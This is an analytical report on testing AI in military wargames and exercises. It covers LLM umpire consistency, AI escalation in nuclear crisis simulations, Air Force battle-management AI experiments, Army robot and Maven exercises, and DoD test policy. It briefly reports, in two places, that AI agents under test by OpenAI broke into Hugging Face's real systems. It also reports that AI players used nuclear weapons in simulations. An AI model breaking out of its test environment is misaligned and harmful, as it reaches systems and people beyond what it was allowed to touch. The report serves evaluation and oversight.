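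The NATO Joint Warfare Centre tested language models as umpires, among other roles, in *Frontlines of Rasputitsa*, an experiment it held on 28 November 2025. In the first of three phases, the AI played a complete game by itself and produced a coherent story, but it made critical procedural errors. In the second phase, people played with its help, and it was better at teaching the rules than at applying them accurately. For the third phase, the organisers rewrote the rules in a structured format, and the AI followed them much more reliably and gave clearer rulings. Such a format might list a weapon's range, the conditions for firing and the possible results as separate entries rather than in a single paragraph.

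Broken rules are particularly misleading when the story remains coherent. An experienced player may notice that a unit has moved twice, but a beginner who is learning the rules from the same AI probably won't. The Joint Warfare Centre gives no error counts, so it is impossible to say how far the structured rules solved the problem. The people involved also had more practice by the third phase, which may explain some of the improvement.

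Epstein does give numbers, for a different question: how often would an AI umpire change its mind? He used 378 actions from nine games about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents being tested by OpenAI broke into the company Hugging Face. All the actions came from a fixed script. For each one, a player claims a percentage chance of success and lists points for and against. The umpire turns these into a target and a bonus, and the action succeeds if a 20-sided die plus the bonus reaches the target. Leaving aside an adjustment for resources, the rigid rule is:

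- target = (100 − claimed percentage) ÷ 5 + 1, rounded to a whole number
- bonus = points for − points against, but never above 3 or below −3

In Epstein's example, the player claims 60 per cent and has a bonus of 2. The target is 40 ÷ 5 + 1 = 9, so a roll of 7 or more succeeds, which is a 70 per cent chance. The player rolls 10 and succeeds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the same action freely and set a target of 12 with no bonus. That lowered the chance to 45 per cent, and the same roll of 10 failed.

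Epstein kept all the die rolls fixed and had Gemini and Anthropic's Opus 5 each rule on every action twice. The table shows how often the second ruling changed a success to a failure, or the reverse.

| AI umpire | Outcomes changed, semi-rigid | Outcomes changed, free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Under free adjudication, Opus 5 gave a different result for about 60 of the 378 actions when it ruled on them a second time. Switching models changed only about three percentage points more of the results than a rerun did, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. The choice of method affected consistency more than the choice of model.

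Replacing the rulebook with a panel of four AI models changed 40 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, so an organiser who looked only at the overall success rate would miss most of these changes. The models could also answer that they were not sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings.

How much this matters depends on how many rulings a conclusion rests on. One finding from the original exercise rested on 15 rulings, and every rerun changed the number of games in which it appeared. Another rested on 190 and held in all nine games under every umpire, except in one rerun, when it held in eight. If analysts conclude from a wargame that four batteries can protect the port, and that conclusion depends on a single ruling about a missile aimed at the fuel depot, they should rerun that ruling before they brief anyone.

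The paper is a preprint without peer review, and Epstein was re-examining an exercise by his own organisation, the Long Game Project. He had no human umpires for comparison, and they might be just as inconsistent. He also had no correct answers, so the results show which method is more stable, not which is more accurate. The rigid rule is perfectly stable, but it starts from the player's own estimate, so a player who exaggerated would get an easier target.

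The US Air Force has introduced software into adjudication on a larger scale. *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform* (Jamison, 2026) reports the first operational use of the Air Force's WarMatrix system in GE 26, a two-week game that ended on 27 March 2026. More than 150 participants played six moves, each covering 24 hours of game time, and physics-based simulations informed the rulings. WarMatrix connects the data and models, uses AI to speed up analysis, and records key decisions with the evidence for them. By this description, the AI supports human umpires rather than replacing them. Jamison gives no figures for the time saved or for how often people overruled the simulations, so it is not yet clear whether human oversight was more than a formality.

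### The dispute over technology in wargames

Supporters of these systems expect them to save time, allow more games and leave records that analysts can check. Wolfe points out that experts who can play an adversary are scarce and have their own biases. Snow Globe can replay a scenario any number of times, and WarMatrix is supposed to let analysts trace an outcome back to the decisions that led to it.

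Compton and colleagues, of the US Naval War College, reply that wargames study how people decide under stress and with incomplete information. More precise results may not improve such a study and can spoil it. If a human umpire rules that an aircraft carrier has survived a missile attack, the players can ask why and argue. If a computer model makes the ruling, people often just accept it, even though data about future weapons are incomplete and many of the assumptions are hidden in code. Players may also start trying to "beat the machine", and commanders may change real war plans to defeat an enemy that a programmer made up.

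These objections apply to different roles, and some are easier to deal with than others.

| Objection | Role it mainly affects | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed results look more certain than the data behind them | Umpire | Show a range of results and the main assumptions |
| People accept the software's answer without checking | Umpire and assistant | Ask for reasons, and plant errors to see who notices |
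| Players learn to beat the machine | Opponent and umpire | Change the opponent or the umpire between games |
| Players prepare for an invented enemy | Opponent | Play several versions of the enemy |
| Nobody knows why AI players escalate | Opponent | Run many games and change one thing at a time |
| The game no longer studies human decisions | All three, but mostly games with AI on every side | Keep people in command of at least one side |

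The last objection is weakest against AI assistants, because if staffs are going to use AI in a real crisis, a game without it examines a way of working they may soon abandon. The objection is strongest against fully automated games, which would not count as wargames under NATO's handbook.

The critics also use simulations. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, describe Global 21, a Naval War College game with more than 700 participants that ran for nine 20-hour days. Its objectives required accurate combat results, so the college used a simulation to help work out which ships each side could find and track. The simulation needed exact positions, speeds and timings, which senior commanders do not normally decide, so a few players had to choose them while it ran. Analysts then had to separate those choices from the commanders' decisions.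 The college also needed more staff, computers and space.

The experience of Global 21's organisers is evidence against the claim that technology saves time, at least for a first attempt at a very large game. They warn that if a model takes an hour to run, designers may plan the turns around the model instead of the decisions they want to study. They also tried AI tools for analysing the game, but these had trouble identifying which of the players' decisions had mattered.

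The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. In their earlier article, Compton and colleagues recommend running simulations before a game to prepare tables of likely results for the umpires to consult. They would also use models to work out which sensors can detect what, since that depends mostly on physics, and AI to sort through notes after the game. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), an article by a practitioner, similarly argues that AI can play the enemy and draft rulings, but a person should make the final call. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether that person will really question the draft, which none of these games measured.

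Records may also be less informative than supporters hope. In the Arctic game, ChatGPT explained each decision, but it tended to describe what a move achieved rather than why it was better than the alternatives. Wolfe wants future prompts to include a request for the rejected options. That would give analysts more to examine, though a language model can produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

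Supporters' best argument for AI players is that they make wargames easier to repeat. Research on why AI players escalate shows the value of repetition, but also how little of it researchers have done. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players act for two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. The two sides avoided war, although they made some demonstrations of nuclear weapons. They avoided war again after Red received additional tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

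This was surprising because the researcher Kenneth Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of his simulations with AI players. The analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the models' training data, which they think contain far more writing about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives matter more, but they ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right.

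A few runs can still rule out a very high rate of nuclear use. Suppose they ran one of the peaceful versions three times. If the chance of nuclear use were 95 per cent in each run, all three games would be peaceful only about once in 8,000 tries (0.05³ = 0.000125), so Payne's figure almost certainly does not apply to their set-up. But if the chance were 20 per cent, all three would be peaceful about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), so the runs would not show that the AI players were safe.

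The two studies also cannot show why their results differed. Payne's players chose from a menu of options, while League and Dawson's could make any move and at first set their own goals. Testing menus and free moves, each with and without an assigned objective, would separate these two factors. Running all four versions with several language models would show how much the results depend on the model, but would not isolate the effect of training data, because the models would differ in other ways too. With AI on both sides, hundreds of runs are practical. They would show how AI players behave, which is useful to know before one plays the enemy in a training game, but not how people would behave.

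The same approach could show how much of Russia's restraint in the Arctic game came from the escalation penalty. The organisers recorded every move, so they could give ChatGPT the same NATO decisions many times, with and without the penalty.

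## The US Air Force's battle-management experiments, 2025–2026

CSIS's proposed uplift studies would compare the same work done with and without AI. The US Air Force has come close to this in a series of experiments with air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets. In two-week events in Las Vegas, programmers build AI tools and battle managers try them in a simulated battle. The Air Force calls each event a Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. It held three in 2025 and combined their tasks in a larger event, MASH, in May 2026.

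The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, and each 2025 event dealt with one of them, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The tools are microservices, small programs that each do one job and plug into a larger system.

Most of the published results come from interviews with the officers in charge and from press releases, many of them written by Deb Henley of Air Force public affairs. Henley's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* describes a five-day forerunner in September 2024, in which organisers judged the software on speed, correctness, completeness and user experience. Completeness meant considering every available aircraft and weapon, so that users wouldn't miss a good option.

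### DASH-1: deciding what can be done

At the first event, in April 2025, four companies and a team of military programmers built tools to work out which responses to something on the battlefield were possible, permissible and desirable. The responses could include rescue and resupply as well as attack. The developers could choose any format or interface, but the tools' recommendations had to meet time limits and comply with the rules of engagement.

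Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that US and Canadian battle managers first fought a simulated battle with their usual tools, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with the new software. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team behind the experiment, said the human-machine team's average decision time fell sevenfold. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Its errors were "on par with human error".

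Only the sevenfold figure compares people using AI with people working alone, but the crews always worked without the software first, so practice may have helped them in the later scenarios, as in Kass's example of the old and new sensors. The later scenarios may also have been easier. Practice alone seems unlikely to make the crews seven times faster, but it could account for part of the gain.

A crew can also decide quickly because it has stopped checking the software's output. Cannon gave the software's error rate but not the team's, so his figures don't show how often battle managers caught the software's mistakes. Deliberately planting errors would have helped to show this.

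### DASH-2: choosing a weapon

In July 2025 six companies and the military programmers built tools to choose the best weapon for a target that the crew had already identified. The best choice was often a combination of systems. One battle manager told DefenseScoop that he might need weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft to support them and a data link.

Developers watched crews work unaided, then tested their code in 45-minute simulations. They often sat next to the battle managers, who corrected the software and explained military terms. In the final demonstrations, organisers compared crews with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). But most of the figures officials released compare software with people, rather than crews with and without the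 tools.

The most striking ones came from Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the team running the series. He said that staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) worked out from this that the AI was 400 times faster:

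| | Staff | AI tools | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 960 seconds | 8 seconds | 120 |
| Courses of action | 3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Courses of action per second | 0.003125 | 1.25 | 400 |

The 400-fold advantage counts a plan as finished as soon as the software produces it, but General Claude also said that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. If a battle manager needed a minute to check each of the ten plans, the whole job would take 608 seconds, or about a minute per plan, compared with just over five minutes per plan for the staff. The software's advantage would then be about fivefold, which is still large.

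Colonel John Ohlund, who had succeeded Cannon, gave different figures, saying that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. He didn't explain how he reached these figures, but he may have averaged several tools or measured the time differently. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, which is too many for any crew to read. The software ranked its solutions, so a crew depends heavily on the best ones being near the top, but officials gave no figures on how often they were.

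Officials also described the quality of the plans differently. The Department of War called the software's accuracy "on par with human performance", while General Claude said that some of the AI plans were not completely viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Breaking Defense points out that a subtle mistake like this is harder to catch than a plan to send tanks on an air mission.

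Both statements can be true, because people make mistakes too. But even at the same error rate, software that produces more plans also produces more bad ones. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid. If staff did equally well, on average about one of their three plans would be bad, compared with three in a set of ten from the software. The crew would have to reject more bad plans when using the software, though they would also have more good ones to choose from.

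Ohlund said that a single change to the algorithm would have raised that company's result from 70 to more than 90 per cent. This was a projection, and the revised tool would need testing on new problems, because developers who have seen which answers were wrong can often correct them without fixing similar mistakes elsewhere.

Battle managers may also need the most help with capabilities from outside the Air Force, and find recommendations about those the hardest to check. The scenario included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities. Several battle managers told DefenseScoop that working with these was challenging but made them think of options outside the Air Force.

 

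One of them, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, added that he lacked the training to fully use other services' systems. An operator who doesn't know what a destroyer can do will welcome a suggestion to use one, but may not notice if it is wrong. Senior Airman Besner Carranza said that the software often gave reasons for its rankings, which made battle managers more confident. This added confidence helps only if battle managers know enough to judge the reasons.

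### DASH-3: drafting the whole plan

In September 2025, battle managers from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom worked on complete courses of action. An airstrike plan, for example, had to cover the route, timing, fuel, refuelling aircraft and jamming as well as the weapon. Other problems were less familiar, such as investigating an unusual electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled Navy ship that was adrift. Participants had an hour for the problems. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missile and jammer statistics.

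Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports these results:

| | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| Options judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% (best tool) |

Ohlund also said the machines were "up to 90% faster". Cutting 19 minutes to less than one is a reduction of about 95 per cent, so he was presumably measuring something else. Henley does not say who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which came from software. If they knew, their expectations could have affected the scores.

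The percentages measure the share of options that were viable, not the share of problems solved, so they may make the staff look worse than they were. A 48 per cent viability rate doesn't mean that a crew failed at half its problems. If a crew drafts three plans for a problem, each with an independent 48 per cent chance of being viable, at least one will be viable 86 per cent of the time (1 − 0.52³ ≈ 0.86). The crew's chance of solving the problem could be much lower, because it still has to pick the right plan and plans by the same people often share a mistake.

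Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations during the experiment, which is encouraging. However, the infrared plan in DASH-2 failed because the software did not account for the weather, which is a different kind of error. The simulation could not fully represent weather in DASH-3 either, so organisers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield, a method called white carding. The experiment therefore did little to test whether the developers had fixed errors like the one in DASH-2.

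### Ohlund's caveats

Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training. Most participants knew air operations, and one airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. A score of 48 per cent on such problems is weak evidence of how the same people would do on an ordinary airstrike.

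The data were also unfamiliar to the battle managers, who normally work on classified networks with real performance figures. Certifying new software for those networks might take months, so the organisers used unclassified approximations, which let six companies and two allies take part. An operator who knows a missile's real range from memory can't use that knowledge if the experiment uses another number, and may use the real one by habit. Made-up data are therefore a bigger problem in a contest between people and software, because they take away part of the people's advantage. Strike Group Defender also uses invented missiles, but this matters less because it teaches general principles.

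Breaking Defense notes that the problems and data were also new to the AI tools. But unfamiliar material can affect people and tools differently. Ohlund said that people were often overwhelmed by the briefing and forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best tools retained all of it. In real work, battle managers would already know much of that material.

Stand-in data can also make the software look more capable than it is. Twenty pages of briefing are far easier to process than a live network with missing, late and contradictory reports. Even in DASH-2, the tools sometimes failed to recognise a message. A tool that does well on stand-in data would need another test on the classified network, which uses different formats and values.

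The organisers also put the operators under time pressure to make the exercise realistic. This was fair, since real battle managers work under pressure, and fatigue and panic do not affect software. However, the result applies only to hurried planning.

The developers of the tool that scored 97 per cent had prepared the briefing unusually carefully, converting the data to a consistent format, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written passages into a form their algorithm could use. This preparation may explain much of the tool's lead. To test this, a third group of people could be given the same cleaned-up data in an ordinary searchable database. If people's score rose from 48 to 80 per cent with the database, most of the gain would come from organising the information rather than from AI planning. In a war, somebody would also have to keep the data organised as they changed.

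None of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If every step took 19 minutes, all 13 would take just over four hours, and cutting one step to a minute would save about 7 per cent of that time. The Air Force hopes to automate parts of the other steps too.

### The best of several tools

The 97 per cent figure is the best tool's score; the other tools' scores are not public. Breaking Defense counts six tools, one from each company, while Henley counts seven teams, including the military programmers.

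The highest of several scores tends to overstate how good the winner is. Suppose six equally good tools each have an 80 per cent chance of producing a viable plan, and judges score each on 20 problems. Each tool will average 16 viable plans, but scores will vary by chance. Any one tool has about a 7 per cent chance of scoring 19 or 20. The chance that at least one of the six does so is 1 − 0.93⁶, or about 35 per cent. On average, the best tool will score about 18.1 out of 20, or 91 per cent, although it is no better than the others. Its expected score on a new set of problems would still be 80 per cent.

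Testing each tool on more problems would reduce the effect. With 200 problems per tool, the best score would average about 84 per cent. The organisers could also choose the winner on one set of problems and report its score on another, which would remove the bias altogether.

Luck of this kind cannot plausibly explain the whole gap in DASH-3. If six tools each produced viable plans only 48 per cent of the time, the best would score 19 or more out of 20 less than once in 10,000 tries. This calculation assumes that a tool's successes are independent, which may not be true when the problems are similar. Even so, the best tool probably did outperform the people on these problems.

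It is less clear that AI tools in general did. The other five or six may have scored 90 per cent or 30 per cent. The human figure also seems to cover all participants, so the best tool is being compared with typical people. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. The best tool's score is still the most relevant to a buyer, if it holds up on new problems.

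### MASH: joining the tools together

MASH combined the three tasks. One tool worked out what could be done about a target, another matched weapons to the possible actions, and a third added the supporting aircraft and other forces to make a complete plan. Six companies and the military programmers took part, and each simulation used tools from different companies. The Air Force Research Laboratory built software called an orchestrator to pass data between the tools. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that members of the Space Force joined the crews for the first time.

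Connecting the tools is a real engineering result, and it depends less on a comparison with people. But mistakes can build up. If three tools are each right 90 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and any error spoils the plan, the whole chain will be right only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). The scores from the 2025 events therefore cannot show how good a combined plan will be. A battle manager who checks the result after each step might catch some errors, but the process would be slower.

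The main published figure comes from one participant, Captain Adam Sochia. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes him as saying that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the tool they completed five or six. This is a useful report from an experienced user, but he gave no count of mistakes, and his team had a week's practice in between.

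Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's work on MASH, reported a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of the plans submitted in the second week. She credited the collaboration between the operators and the developers, who sat directly behind them and quickly changed the software in response to their comments. The tools and the operators probably both improved.

In July 2026 Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the MASH data was still being analyzed, but that early trends matched those from the previous events. The Air Force held another DASH that month. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes the July DASH scenarios and reports officials' conclusions, but gives no scores for either event.

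### Which questions the results answer

The series raises three questions that are easy to confuse.

| Question | Comparison needed | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI plan better than people? | AI alone and people alone | Speed and number of plans in DASH-2; speed and viability in DASH-3 |
| Do people plan better with AI? | People with AI and people alone | Decision time in DASH-1; Sochia's account of MASH |
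| Does repeated use train the team? | The same crew over time, with the software unchanged | Frost's general remark about the second week of MASH |

The results give a partial answer to the question about AI and people working separately, and no answer to the others. At least one well-prepared tool produced plans much faster than people did on unfamiliar problems, and judges considered far more of its plans viable.

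They say less about people working with AI. DASH-1 and Sochia's account suggest that crews finish more work, but neither shows whether the final decisions improve. A better tool does not guarantee a better team. If a crew reviews 100 plans from a tool that is 97 per cent viable, it can remove at most three bad ones. Rejecting just 4 per cent of the good ones would cost it about four good plans. Frost told Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that human-machine teams would be able to outperform any person or machine working alone. That may prove right, but it would take scores for all three to show it, and the Air Force has not released them. (A later section explains how to calculate such a gain.)

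The Air Force probably has some of the necessary data. The 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the research laboratory, recorded operators' performance, workload and teamwork in DASH-2. A photograph published with Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* shows the wing's specialists analysing workload data on 22 July 2026. Frost said the data from that event confirmed that air and space operators face the same basic mental demands and that a well-designed team can free up an operator's attention. The laboratory does not appear to have published a paper with the workload or team scores behind these conclusions.

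Nothing published shows whether repeated use trains the team. To find out, the organisers could keep a copy of the first week's software and bring in new crews at the end:

| | First week's software | Final software |
|---|---|---|
| **New crew** | Starting point | Effect of better software |
| **Crew with two weeks' practice** | Effect of practice | Both effects together |

All four groups would need equally difficult problems. Each group would also need several crews, because one crew may simply be better than another. If the practised crews did better than the new ones with the same software, they would have learned something from the event. Seeded errors would show whether they had learned to judge the software or only to use it faster.

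Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron in 2025, told DefenseScoop that the sprints' results would help the Air Force specify exactly what software it wants to buy. The service did not design the sprints mainly to train crews. Changing the tools every day makes sense for specifying software, but it makes the crews' progress almost impossible to measure.

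## Live exercises and operational tests

The DASH organisers had to announce bad weather because their simulation could not fully represent it. In a live exercise, clouds hide the target, dust gets into the drones and hills block radio signals. Organisers can write many such problems into a simulator scenario, but they cannot include problems they have not thought of.

Simulators also tend to start with everything in place. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment, whereas a simulator crew would normally have working radios. Machines in the field need charging, cleaning and repair, often by the same people who operate them. If each of five robots has an independent 90 per cent chance of working on a given morning, all five will work on only 59 per cent of mornings (0.9⁵). Soldiers also get tired after several days. A commander who doubts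 that a tool is worth the trouble can leave it unused, an option that laboratory participants seldom have.

### Robots at Fort Irwin

In March 2024 the US Army took more than 240 pieces of technology to Fort Irwin, a training area in California, for an experiment called Project Convergence Capstone 4. Some of it came from the British, Canadian, Australian, French and Japanese forces. Defense News' *The robots are coming* (2024) describes the final scene, in which an infantry company set out to retake a village. Small drones scouted ahead. A larger one dropped mortar rounds on a roof and throwable robots on the ground, while armed robotic vehicles covered the advancing troops. The Army wanted robots rather than soldiers to make first contact with an enemy.

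A ground robot launched a line charge, a string of explosives that clears a path through a minefield, but the charge did not explode as intended. Army leaders said such glitches were common and that a working version would be much safer than sending soldiers. In combat, though, a commander might have to send soldiers towards the unexploded charge, exposing them to the kind of risk the robot was meant to remove.

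The Army's own jamming also brought down a friendly drone swarm. Alexander Miller, technology chief to the head of the Army, said the service fixed the problem by turning on a feature that manages how Wi-Fi traffic is routed. The drones and the jamming equipment may each have worked properly alone. A set of 240 devices has 28,680 possible pairs (240 × 239 ÷ 2), and testing one pair every ten minutes, day and night, would take more than six months. A crowded live event tests many of these combinations at once, although it may not reveal which one caused a failure.

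The experiment provides much weaker evidence that robots make an infantry company fight better. Defense News reports no comparison with a company that attacked without robots, and no count of the soldiers needed to control them. That count matters because Miller said robots should not take riflemen away from the fight. The Army still said it was ready to move forward and asked Congress for $33 million to start equipping units. Benjamin Jensen, the CSIS researcher who later criticised the Pentagon's testing of AI, was optimistic about the idea but warned that armies often need years to build new formations, even around proven equipment.

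In March 2025 the Army returned to Fort Irwin for Capstone 5, in which the other US services helped it retake the training area from a fictional invader. According to Defense One's *Army’s latest networked-warfare experiment ‘took back’ Fort Irwin* (2025), the event pointed to a need for even more robots and for combining offensive and defensive fire.

### The 18th Airborne Corps and Maven

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps has worked for much longer on the Maven Smart System, which gathers satellite images and other sensor data, uses AI to highlight possible targets, and passes strike requests up the chain of command. The corps develops and practises with the system in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. According to the Department of War, the series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise at the corps' headquarters and now takes place three times a year.

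Soldiers practise the whole process of finding a target, checking that it is lawful, ranking it against others, assigning a unit and firing. They start with simple simulations and finish by firing live rounds at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown's CSET, reports that developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises. Engineers sat beside the soldiers, taught them to use the software and noted what frustrated them. Sometimes two companies built competing versions of the same tool.

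During this work, soldiers noticed that one algorithm performed worse as the weather changed and told the developers, who made it work better across different conditions. At other times, operators switched algorithms off when they saw the accuracy drop. Probasco regards this as justified scepticism, in contrast to the soldiers' early view that the technology didn't work. Their decisions are also some evidence that users can learn when to reject a machine's output, although nobody has published how often they switched off an algorithm that was still working well.

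Letting soldiers switch a tool off can distort the test results. Suppose an algorithm is right 95 per cent of the time in clear weather and 70 per cent in cloud, with half the images taken in each. Its accuracy across all the images is 82.5 per cent. If soldiers distrust it in cloud and switch it off for four-fifths of the cloudy images, its measured accuracy will rise to about 91 per cent. Testers can avoid this by letting the algorithm run in the background, with its output hidden from the soldiers.

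Probasco reports that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the US targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. But the older cell worked in a real war, and the two totals may not cover the same jobs. Probasco does not explain how performance was measured, and relied largely on interviews with people who had worked on the project. The software probably reduced the staff needed, since it replaced a slow manual process, but the claim of a hundredfold reduction needs better evidence.

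Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. If a cell of 20 people worked at that rate, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, or 36 seconds from each person if two people checked it.

### How an operational test differs from an exercise

Probasco writes that the Scarlet Dragon exercises served as operational tests during Maven's development. Real users worked with the software in these exercises, but a formal operational test has stricter requirements.

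| | Live exercise | Operational test |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Whoever takes part, sometimes with developers beside them | Typical users, with no more help than they would have in service |
| Equipment | Often a prototype, which may change overnight | The version that troops will receive, or one very close to it |
| Standard for success | Organisers may decide afterwards what counted | Testers write it down beforehand |
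| Evaluators | Often the unit or office that wants the equipment | People independent of the developer and the buyer |

Each requirement removes an excuse for failure or a source of bias. For instance, if the port's air-defence software fails with a typical crew, its developer cannot argue that an expert would have succeeded. For cybersecurity testing, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) calls for representative users and surroundings, which can include maintenance staff, the help desk and training materials as well as the software.

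The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational tests of AI systems. Testers must examine how well users can predict what the system will do, including when it goes beyond its normal limits, and whether they notice and react to unexpected behaviour. Testing users' predictions could have exposed the confusion over Patriot's automatic mode before it led to the F/A-18 pilot's death. The manual also lists users' confidence in the system, a measure with the same weakness as a trust rating.

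Evaluators must keep some test data that the developers never see. The data must resemble real operations and include situations that differ from the training data. For the port, they might include radar recordings of a new airliner route. Software that had only learned the old routes would do well on the developers' tests but badly on these recordings.

AI systems often change after delivery, so the manual extends testing into service. Each programme needs a plan for monitoring its system and criteria for retesting it. But practice does not yet match these requirements. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of them did not know whether anyone would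 continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small share of the 378 uses of AI the department had counted by February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

The 2024 manual also excludes generative AI, including large language models, until test procedures for it mature, but commanders are already using it. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that US Central Command used the language model Claude, through Maven, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury.

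Since January 2026, the Pentagon's AI strategy has called for adopting the newest models within 30 days of their release, and a special board can waive testing requirements that are not set by law. A model may be out of date before a traditional test ends, which is a reasonable argument for moving quickly, but 30 days is a third of a Scarlet Dragon cycle. A short test before adoption would be easier to defend if the department reliably monitored systems afterwards, but the GAO survey gives reason to doubt that it does.

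### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

DOT&E, the office whose reports criticised the Patriot upgrade, oversees operational tests across the US armed forces. CBS News explains that, by law, no weapon system can go into full production without its approval. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he argued that some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of good equipment.

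The size of the cut depends on whether one counts authorised posts or the people working in the office. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), a critic of the decision, cites GAO's count of 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, while Military Times counted 82 civilians working there. The number of programmes under the office's oversight also fell, from 265 to 173, but the number per authorised civilian post rose from about two to nearly six. The office also lost its outside analysts.

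GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some of their programmes. For about two months, staff also had no access to the central store of test data, which the outside analysts managed. Fewer experts may record fewer faults, so a drop in reported problems would not show that weapons had improved. The shortage of expertise matters particularly for human-machine teams, because the evaluator has to understand both the software and the crew's job to see why they fail together.

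### The costs of realism

Live rounds, heavy vehicles and low-flying aircraft can kill people, so safety rules exclude some of the situations that most need testing. For example, organisers have to simulate a shot at a friendly aircraft, and the crew knows that the shot is simulated.

Live events also use up fuel, ammunition, equipment and the time of whole units. At Scarlet Dragon, companies bore part of the cost. Probasco heard that some started work before they had a contract and others took part at a loss. Young companies may be unable to do this, so an exercise may test the tools of companies that can afford to take part rather than the best tools available.

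Live exercises are expensive, so they can't be repeated often. With three exercises a year, a fault that appears in one exercise in twenty will turn up about once every seven years on average. A simulator can run the same situation hundreds of times in a week, but this helps find the fault only if the simulator can reproduce it.

Secrecy limits what others can learn from each event. Armed forces have good reason to hide a weakness that an enemy could exploit, and Probasco left out details of Maven because troops were using it. But secrecy also protects weak claims from scrutiny. By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon had removed DOT&E's public annual reports from the office's website. It called this a security measure, although all the reports were unclassified. The watchdog group POGO found that the files, though no longer linked, were still accessible on 17 August, and republished them.

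Exercises and tests may also harm people outside them. Jamming can disrupt civilian radios and navigation beyond the training area, and a drone that loses its link may come down on a road. Software can also reach systems outside the test. OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 incident with Hugging Face acknowledges that AI agents under test reached Hugging Face's real systems.

### From the field back to the simulator

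Because live events are scarce, engineers need to get as much as possible out of each failure. They could investigate a fault like the one that brought down the drone swarm as follows:

1. During the exercise, record radio signals, positions, weather, software versions and operators' actions, all against the same clock.
2. Replay the event in a simulation. If the simulated swarm keeps flying, the model lacks something that mattered in the field.
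3. Once the swarm falls as it did in the exercise, change one thing at a time, such as the jammer's power, the number of drones or the Wi-Fi routing.
4. Fix the fault, then test the fix on the original event and on others that the developers have not seen.
5. Return to the field with a different layout and fly the swarm near a jammer again.

The repetitions matter because a fix can seem to work by luck. Suppose jamming brings down a swarm on 30 per cent of its flights. After a useless fix, the next flight would still have a 70 per cent chance of going well, but ten good flights in a row would have only about a 3 per cent chance. The simulation can supply most of these flights cheaply. It may also reproduce a failure for the wrong reason, so engineers should write down which flights they expect to fail before the next live event.

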